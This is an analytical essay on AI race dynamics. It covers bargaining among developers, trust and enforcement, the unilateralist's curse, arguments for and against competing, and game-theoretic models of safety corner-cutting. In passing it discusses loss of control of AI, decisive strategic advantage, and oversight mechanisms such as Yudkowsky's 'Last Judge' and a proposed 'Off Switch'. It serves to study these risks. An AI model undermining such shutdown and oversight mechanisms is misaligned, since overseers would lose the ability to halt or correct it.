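A bargain can be good for everyone who takes part in it and still produce a mediocre future. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard trade between people who partly agree as the most likely route to a near-best future, but they doubt that such a future would come about unless someone wanted it enough to bargain for it. Adam Smith's butcher and baker provide dinner out of self-interest because their customers can pay them. But people who don't yet exist can't pay anyone to create them, and AI servants might be unable to ask for better lives.

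People would not necessarily become more generous as they grew richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. This suggests that wealth alone does not make people generous, though billionaires today may be a poor guide to a society millions of times richer.

Concentrating power makes it less likely that anyone in power has the right values. Rulers are not a random sample of people, but if they were, and one person in a thousand would work out what makes a future best and care about it, a group of ten rulers would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of ten thousand would almost certainly include one.

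Spreading power also allows bargains that a small group would not make. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on such a good at one cent, and a dollar spent on themselves at a dollar. Nobody would pay alone. But if a thousand people agreed to give a dollar each, each would get $10 of value. If only ten people held all the power, the same agreement would give each only ten cents of value for their dollar, so they would refuse it.

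Someone who thinks everyone else's values are poor might prefer to seek power for themselves. In reply, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If no two people's values converge, this might raise the future's value by a millionth of what complete control would achieve. If many people would converge after reflection, the same person could probably do more by spending their life making survival or a good future slightly more likely. The comparison is convincing for nearly everyone, but MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for people who can multiply their power enormously, and the head of a leading AI developer might be one of them.

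### Promises after someone has won

Any bargain over the future has to hold even after one party no longer needs the others. In the calculation above, an equal split was worth accepting at even odds. But suppose a developer has only a probability *k* of receiving its share, and otherwise gets nothing. The smallest share it should accept rises to *q* × *s* / (*c* × *k*). At those odds, an equal split is acceptable only if *k* is at least two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of keeping its word should therefore race, even though both would be better off if they could trust each other.

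Ord separates two kinds of trust. Factual trust means believing that the other party will do what it promised. Ordinary contracts secure this with inspections and penalties, or money that a party forfeits if it breaks the deal. But no sum would deter a developer that expected to control the world. Counterfactual trust means believing that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Ord worries that someone might start eating meat so that others will pay them to stop. A developer could similarly exaggerate its plans to race so that others would offer it more to slow down.

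MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, for example between groups dividing up space. But developers need a contract before superintelligence exists, so they cannot rely on this for their most important bargain. Tomasik points out that a race consists of many smaller steps, and developers can reward or punish each other along the way. That works until the last step, after which the loser cannot retaliate. He also suggests giving every faction a presence in each galaxy so that they can keep one another in check. The equivalent before AGI would be joint control of the computers and the model, so that neither party could take them for itself.

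Another possibility is to create a power strong enough to enforce agreements. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that policy might favour paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically. This would help against outsiders who broke an agreement, but if the enforcer broke it, the other parties would have nobody to enforce it.

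### People outside the bargain

Under the sharing formula, anyone with no chance of winning gets nothing. Most countries have no developer near the front, and animals and future generations cannot enter the race. Tomasik admits that compromises between powerful groups necessarily follow the rule that "might makes right". Ord notes that a moral trade is certain to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it, although he thinks trades involving people of all views would rarely do harm overall.

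Groups outside the bargain could still get what they want if it takes few resources. Giving every living person a long and comfortable life would take a tiny fraction of the resources within reach, so a winner who cared about them even slightly could do it while giving up very little. But the winner could later withdraw that support, whereas parties to the bargain have some means of defending their share.

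CEV includes every living person, whether or not they have power, but Yudkowsky accepted that it might let a majority harm a minority. If 80% of people were selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong. His safeguard was a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and switch the AI off but not alter it, which would protect a minority only if the judge cared about them.

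### Threats and intolerable outcomes

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. If he agrees, he loses resources he would have used well, and if he refuses, animals may suffer. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats.

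Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. If resources spent on causing suffering do ten times as much harm as the same resources could do good, spending 5% of all resources this way would cancel more than half of the good done by the other 95%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should work hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. They acknowledge that they have not studied the subject closely, and that some researchers avoid publishing on it for fear of encouraging threats.

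Some outcomes may be so bad that sharing with groups who want them is worse than disaster. Suppose a developer believes, for example, that its rival would fill space with suffering, and so scores its own complete control at 1, disaster at 0 and its rival's complete control at −2. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% with sharing and 60% with racing, an equal split is worth 0.9 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.45, and racing at even odds is worth 0.6 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.3. Racing scores higher only because it makes disaster more likely, and this developer prefers disaster to either an equal split or an even chance of complete control.

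In such a case the parties would do better to bargain over what each may do than over how much each controls. In one of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. The company's opponents agree to let it use the method, but only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. But people often treat some values as sacred, and Tomasik notes that offering these people money can make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing when their opponents offer a concession on one of their own sacred values.

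### When the most optimistic group decides

Groups that want exactly the same future can still cause a disaster if they judge the risks separately and any one of them can act alone, making the others' restraint useless. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five developers each test a system that is in fact dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

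1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 developers it is 88%. This can happen even if no one is reckless, because the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic mistake.

Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate this danger, but if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one of them will block a safe system 41% of the time. A majority vote has less than a 1% chance of either mistake. However, developers that use similar tests will often be wrong together, which would make the vote less reliable. A bargain over the future therefore also needs a rule for deciding when a system is safe enough to release, and the members who lose the vote have to obey it.

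Without such a rule, Tomasik recommends that people treat disagreement as evidence that they may be wrong, while still arguing for unpopular ideas that deserve a hearing. A developer whose tests indicate that a system is safe should therefore become less confident if it learns that four competent rivals tested something similar and decided not to release it. It can learn this only if the rivals publish their decisions, which they may be reluctant to do while competing.

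## The case for competing

Some of the people who worry most about AI have decided to build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended that decision and also argues that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. Other writers favour competition because they think that cooperation would give too much power to a few companies or governments, or that a slowdown would lead to more deaths.

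### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic calls its work on a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier, because otherwise less careful ones will be.

A careful developer might build AGI first and avoid mistakes that a rival would have made. It might also change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety too. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks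 wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei likewise rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Suppose, for illustration, that without the careful developer, whoever finishes first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer would have only a 10% chance of causing one if it finished first, and it has a 30% chance of finishing first if it joins the race. Its care then lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. But another competitor speeds up the race and leaves everyone less time for safety. The developer should join only if this adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk.

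But every developer can make this calculation with itself as the careful one. Suppose four companies each believe these figures about themselves, and each one that joins adds 2 points to the risk. All four join, each expecting to lower the risk by 1 point. If none is more careful than the rest, together they raise the risk from 20% to 28%. So a developer's own opinion of its carefulness is poor evidence, and outsiders need some way to check how careful it is.

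Publishing safety methods would be one sign of good faith. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a company with a real plan for controlling AGI would want its competitors to have the plan too, since losing to a controlled AGI is better than losing to an uncontrolled one. He concludes that companies claiming to have a secret plan are lying.

Staying at the front also puts a careful developer under the same pressures as other developers. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because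 the government can punish banks severely.

Anthropic's best answer may be that a developer at the front can offer to slow down, which a company that had never built a frontier model could not. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. But this answer fits poorly with the original bet. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", yet by September he was asking for it. If developers can agree to slow down, powerful AI may still be coming, but how soon it comes depends partly on them.

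### Should democracies lead?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a future AI system as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Groups of ten million could each work on a task such as military strategy, making drones or designing weapons. He thinks an army with such a system fighting one whose AI was three years behind could be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. AI might also let autocrats make their repression permanent.

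He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition. Its members would share chips and the equipment for making them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. This plan is more generous than simply beating China, because it offers rivals a share of the benefits. But it doesn't offer them a share of the control, which a rival with a real chance of winning would demand.

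The argument is strongest when the alternative is a permanent dictatorship, a case in which even maxipok can favour racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead could make AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend one year on alignment and still be in front. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying that a leader could "cash in" parts of its lead in this way.

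Rendall and colleagues find the plan hard to believe. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would choose to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. An American monopoly might even produce a dictator at home. A leading country also needs to know how long its lead is to use it safely, and AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

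It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has loosened its own export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that talk of a race could start one. This is a good reason not to exaggerate the threat, but China could still take the lead if democracies slowed down alone.

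### Why winning might not be worth it

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark calls the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race". He thinks both countries would lose if either built AGI now, because researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gains something over its rival. He would have each country set safety standards for AI, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and allow only "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control. Developers of AGI would have to quantify its risk, as makers of jet engines do for their engines, which must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour of flight. In his plan, each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and the two could then press the rest of the world to follow.

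The central disagreement is probably over whether losing control of AI is more likely than permanent authoritarianism, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he would put permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could accept much more risk from AI to keep a dictator from winning. Tegmark's conclusion follows only if loss of control is very likely.

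In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) try to avoid that dispute. For the sake of argument, they accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They think any case for racing needs both premises, and they ask what else would follow from them.

One consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the premise that they are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that large is unlikely to stay secret. Or its rivals might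 hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and an American victory far from certain.

The same premises make loss of control more dangerous. Anything able to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for other states to catch up, which is also when people would find it hardest to keep control. Finally, if the project succeeded, whoever controlled it would have overwhelming power over their own country as well as foreign ones, and could use it to end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

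Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. States in a trust dilemma mainly need a reliable way to check on each other.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who justifies a race by promising total dominance. But it shows only that the dangers grow with the prize, not that they outweigh it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. A government that put the chance at 1%, and was convinced that its rival would otherwise impose a permanent dictatorship, could accept much of their reasoning and still race.

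The risk of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, suspect that officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Checking on a rival may be harder than Katzke and Futerman hope. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the rest of the economy, and inspections have worked before under those conditions. In 2026, however, Anthropic both sells Claude to the public and uses it to lead much of its AI research, so inspectors might struggle to tell an ordinary product from a tool for building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably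 let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run.

### When cooperation concentrates power

Cooperation also has dangers. Finnveden and colleagues argued that an institution with the backing of most of the world's major powers could use AGI to lock in its values for millions of years. An agreement meant to prevent a disaster could grow into such an institution. Competition is risky, but it leaves several parties able to resist if one abuses its power.

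Critics of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development mostly worry about a cartel, in which companies agree not to compete, usually so that they can charge more. The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) that a moratorium would remove competition and so rescue companies that lose money on every new customer. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he adds that the American giants would like protection from China. The investor David Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already form a duopoly. He regards safety as a company's basic duty and sees no reason to reward it with exemptions from antitrust law or liability, according to *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, an item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

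The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made similar complaints for years. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with rules that only a firm with fleets of lawyers could follow (Fortune, 2023). In April 2026, before Amodei's call for a slowdown, a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) urged American regulators to consider market power when deciding which collaborations between companies to protect. The firm invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in these rules. Frazier, who admires much of Amodei's thinking, also worries that high compliance costs would favour established companies and concentrate power.

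The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could save the leading companies a great deal of money, but a selfish motive does not make an agreement harmful. Fishing quotas raise the price of fish, which benefits the boat owners who hold them, and they can also keep the fish from dying out. The idea of a slowdown came from employees as well as executives. More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan (Nolan 2026). The newsletter The AI Daily Brief describes a narrow request, signed by employees as individuals, for government support of an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

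Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent AI developers from agreeing to even a verified pause. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services proposed a class action alleging that the developers had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). An antitrust exemption would solve the legal problem, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

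A merged project would concentrate power further. If one government-led project absorbed all the leading developers, it could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading. Barnett and Scher (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025) credit an American national project with both advantages but still rate its risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in as high. A single international project would remove one motive for war, but whoever took control of it would have no rival left. Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants both to face real checks.

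Developers can, however, accept common limits without sharing control of their projects. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development everywhere and halt it if necessary. Developers would not have to merge their projects or hand over their models. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in from a halt as middling, the same as for leaving private companies mostly alone. Under a similar proposal by Amodei for the United States, independent testers would examine powerful models for four specific dangers. The government could block a model only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

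Whoever operates such a switch would still have a great deal of power, but the power to stop a model is much less useful to a would-be dictator than the power to run one. The worst failure would be for a government to halt every project except its own, because the limit would then create the monopoly it was supposed to prevent. So the rules have to bind governments as well as companies, and outsiders have to be able to check that they do.

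### What a delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people who could have lived will die during any slowdown. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits as a drawback of their own plan, and accept that a halt might last decades.

Whether a delay is worth this loss depends on whose lives count. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Suppose that AI would let everyone alive when it arrived live for a very long time, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. For someone who counts only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

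For someone who also counts all future people, however, Bostrom's figures from 2003 imply that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by as little as a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Delay can be worthwhile even if only present people count. Suppose the risk is 20% now and safety research would halve it every four years. The first year of delay lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, far more than the 0.75 needed to justify it, and further delay remains worthwhile until nine years have passed. But if research lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point each year, it would be better to go ahead at once, even with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI would give people very long lives. If AI added only a few years of life, people who died before it arrived would lose much less, and smaller gains in safety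 would justify waiting.

A slowdown also need not delay every benefit. Tegmark thinks tool AI can provide nearly everything people now want from AI, including medical research, and that AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. He may be too hopeful about the hardest diseases, which could need more capable systems. But Amodei points out that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he suggests shortening this, for example by using AI to predict whether a drug is toxic. A government could therefore slow the most dangerous AI research and still get some treatments to patients sooner.

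### Competing over products, speed and values

Companies can compete to sell the best products, to advance AI fastest, or to decide whose values shape the future. Much of the case against cartels concerns products. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* argues that without competition, consumers get worse products, slower progress and fewer choices. An agreed limit on the most powerful models would slow some of that progress, but developers could still compete within it on price, reliability and safety, as airlines do while flying only certified aircraft.

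The case for speed is weaker. A careful developer needs to keep up with its rivals, which it could do just as well if everyone slowed down together. Democracies that want a lead can get one by slowing their rivals. Amodei can therefore call for both a slower pace and tighter controls on chip exports without contradicting himself. The cost of delay is the only reason to value speed for its own sake, and it gives no developer a reason to finish first, because a patient benefits equally whoever builds the AI that finds the cure.

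The main argument for competing over values is Amodei's argument that democracies should lead in AI. It justifies a good deal of effort to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but much less effort to make one's own ideal prevail over other tolerable futures. To justify competing for its own ideal, a developer would also have to believe that this ideal is far better than the alternatives, and that it is right about this even though its rivals believe the same of theirs. A Chinese official who feared permanent American domination could use every step of Amodei's reasoning to argue for a Chinese lead.

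## A race modelled as one choice of how careful to be

A developer that cuts its safety work to get ahead gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society*, 2016) works out where this process would stop if every developer acted in its own interest. Its model is simple enough to solve by hand.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to *m* (µ in the paper), with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and otherwise succeeds.

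A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger *m* is, the less a team can gain by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough for the weakest possible team to draw level with the strongest if *m* is 1, but closes only a tenth of the gap if *m* is 10.

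The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that heavy investment in precautions may put a firm at a disadvantage, as the model assumes.

### Where the cutting stops

Suppose two teams have *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety of 0.8, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team cut its safety to 0.7 while its rival stayed at 0.8, it would win 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff would rise to 0.595 × 0.7, or about 0.42. Each team therefore has a reason to cut its safety.

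The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team cut its safety to 0.4 or raised it to 0.6, it would expect about 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both teams would have expected 0.50 if they had stayed at complete safety, but either could then have gained by cutting first.

The general result comes from comparing the gain and the cost of a very small cut, ε, when every team has chosen the same *s*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which is *se*, so the gain is ε × *se*/*m*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The cost is ε × 1/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal:

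*se*/*m* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *m*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. As *s* falls, a team gains less from cutting safety further, because winning with an AI that will probably cause a disaster is worth little. This keeps the teams from dropping all precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, which is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding a team doesn't change the gain from a small cut, but it makes each team less likely to win, so each has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

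### What the teams know

Now let each team know its own capability but not anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues call this private information. In equilibrium a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak teams cut corners to have any chance at all. With two teams, *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses only 0.5, which is what every team would have chosen in ignorance, and all the others choose less. The strongest team always wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

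With public information, every team knows every capability, and only the leader's advantage over the second team matters. Call this advantage Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. It would then expect almost *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives the leader's safety:

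*s* = Δ/*e*

At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3, and two teams that are exactly level take no precautions.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | *m* | *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
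| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. When capability matters more and enmity is high, public information becomes more dangerous than private information. With private information, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, but with public information a reckless team wins whenever the top two are close in capability. At *m* = 10 and *e* = 1, two teams face a risk of 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. In the third row, enmity is lower and a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety, so public information is safer than private information.

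### Advice for developers

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, unless the risk is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. A compromise over values would also lower enmity by making a rival's victory less bad.

Low enmity does not always keep the risk low, though. With private information, two teams with *m* = 1 and an enmity of only 0.01 still face a 34% risk. Each team beats only weaker rivals, and weaker rivals take fewer precautions. So even a team that barely cares who wins wants to stay ahead of them, much as Anthropic wants to stay ahead of less careful companies.

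Merging teams usually lowers the risk too. With no information or with public information, fewer teams always means less risk, except when teams without information already choose complete safety. With private information, more teams can mean less risk if capability matters a great deal. At *m* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

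The advice about information is harder to use. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to having no information, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know much more, and they cannot forget it. They could keep more secrets, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, similarly find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back when they can respond to each other over time. The information result is therefore weak support for secrecy among developers that hope to cooperate.

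### Adding luck

In the original model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two states but add luck. A state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*d* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *d* is how decisive the race is. If *d* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *d* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As *d* grows without limit, the model turns back into the original.

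Luck makes both states more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It also changes the result about information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and *m* at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *d* is above about 6. Below that, the main effect of public information is that states learn when they are far behind and stop taking risks to catch up. No information is still at least as safe as private information.

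Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a race, when nobody knows which research will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They also warn that hype can itself be dangerous, since a state that wrongly believes the race is decisive will take needless risks. But nobody has measured *d* for AI, and a developer would need at least a rough estimate of it to know whether to favour openness or secrecy.

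### When the losers are dangerous too

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a dangerous system trained by the team in second place does no harm. This is hard to believe of AI companies, which release models within months of one another and can lose control of a system before releasing it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well. Each state then cares less about its own safety level, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. In the earlier case of two teams with no information (*m* = 1 and *e* = 1), their formula gives a safety of 0.25 instead of 0.5 if both teams' precautions matter equally and there is no luck. The risk therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

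*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which any player can cause a catastrophe and the least careful player determines the risk. Being more careful than that player doesn't make anyone safer and lowers the chance of winning, so in equilibrium all players are equally careful. How careful they are depends only on the player that most wants to win.

This can happen even when the prize is small. Suppose two players each value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. In Polborn's numerical example, the best equilibrium then has a 7% risk of catastrophe if strength has a moderate effect on who wins, and a 42% risk if the effect is very large. It is also always an equilibrium for both players to be completely reckless, because neither could prevent a catastrophe by holding back alone.

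### How many developers?

In Polborn's model, two is the worst number of competitors, provided that no competitor values winning more than it fears catastrophe. Other models give the opposite result. The table compares the risk of catastrophe in three models. The column for Armstrong and colleagues assumes no information, *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, and the column for Polborn assumes that strength has a very large effect. The remaining column comes from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which each company chooses once how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable.

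| Competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 32% |

Only the direction of change in each column means much. Gan, for example, takes the 75% figure for three companies from a published scenario and fits the model to it.

The columns move in different directions because the models treat responsibility differently. In Polborn's model, a player that causes a catastrophe suffers all of it, regardless of the number of players. A small increase in strength is also less likely to win the prize when there are more rivals. In Gan's model, each company accounts for a smaller share of the total danger as companies are added, so each has less reason to slow down. Gan also tries a version in which the danger from each company is fixed. Companies may then race less hard as their number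 grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which have up to five companies.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Polborn is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is about which assumptions fit AI.

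Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which each firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it might as well try to win. The model of Armstrong and colleagues cannot produce this result, because it treats disaster as the worst outcome and doesn't specify how good a world without the AI would be. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and above the critical number it also increases the risk instead of reducing it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, they see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and in a government project that puts safety before speed.

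They also think that if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. In the main version of Gan's model, a little restraint by one company has no effect on its rivals, and a lot slows them only partly. A common rule for all three companies would cut the risk from 75% to 6% and lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

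In Gan's model, companies would slow down just as much if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead by hurrying. This is consistent with the result that openness can be dangerous. A company that learns how capable its rival is may discover that it can win by cutting corners, but not if both have all the same findings. Real companies would publish late and keep some work private, which would bring back part of the race.

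### Unequal enmity and agreements

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If two teams have different enmities and both capabilities are public, the calculation above still works, but the *e* in Δ/*e* is the enmity of the team that is behind. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 will choose a safety of 0.3 if its rival sees defeat as a disaster, even if the leader itself would not mind losing. So a leading developer can make itself safer by giving the developers behind it less reason to fear defeat.

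One way to do that is to promise them part of the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the original model. The winner gives a fraction *t* of its gains to good causes, and *w* measures how bad the firms consider those donations, on the same scale as enmity. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

*e* × (1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*)

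Suppose *e* is 1 and *w* is 0.2. If two firms pledge half the prize, their effective enmity falls to 0.56. With public information and *m* = 1, the risk of disaster drops from 67% to 45%, and each firm's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36. If they pledge the whole prize, neither gains by winning, so both choose complete safety and each expects a payoff of 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no firm would bind itself alone. But Bova and colleagues accept that the winner might become powerful enough to ignore it.

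Lower enmity can also help when developers have only two options. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a government either pauses completely, at *s* = 1, or races at *s* = 0.85, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If these options are put into Armstrong and colleagues' game, with two teams, no information and *m* = 1, then at an enmity of *e* = 1 each team does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At *e* = 0.5, each team does better by pausing if its rival pauses (an expected payoff of 0.75 against 0.72) and by racing if its rival races (0.638 against 0.633), which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

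A team in this game cannot be sure its rival will be careful, because both choose at the same time and only once. Real developers choose again with each new model and can sometimes see what their rivals have done.

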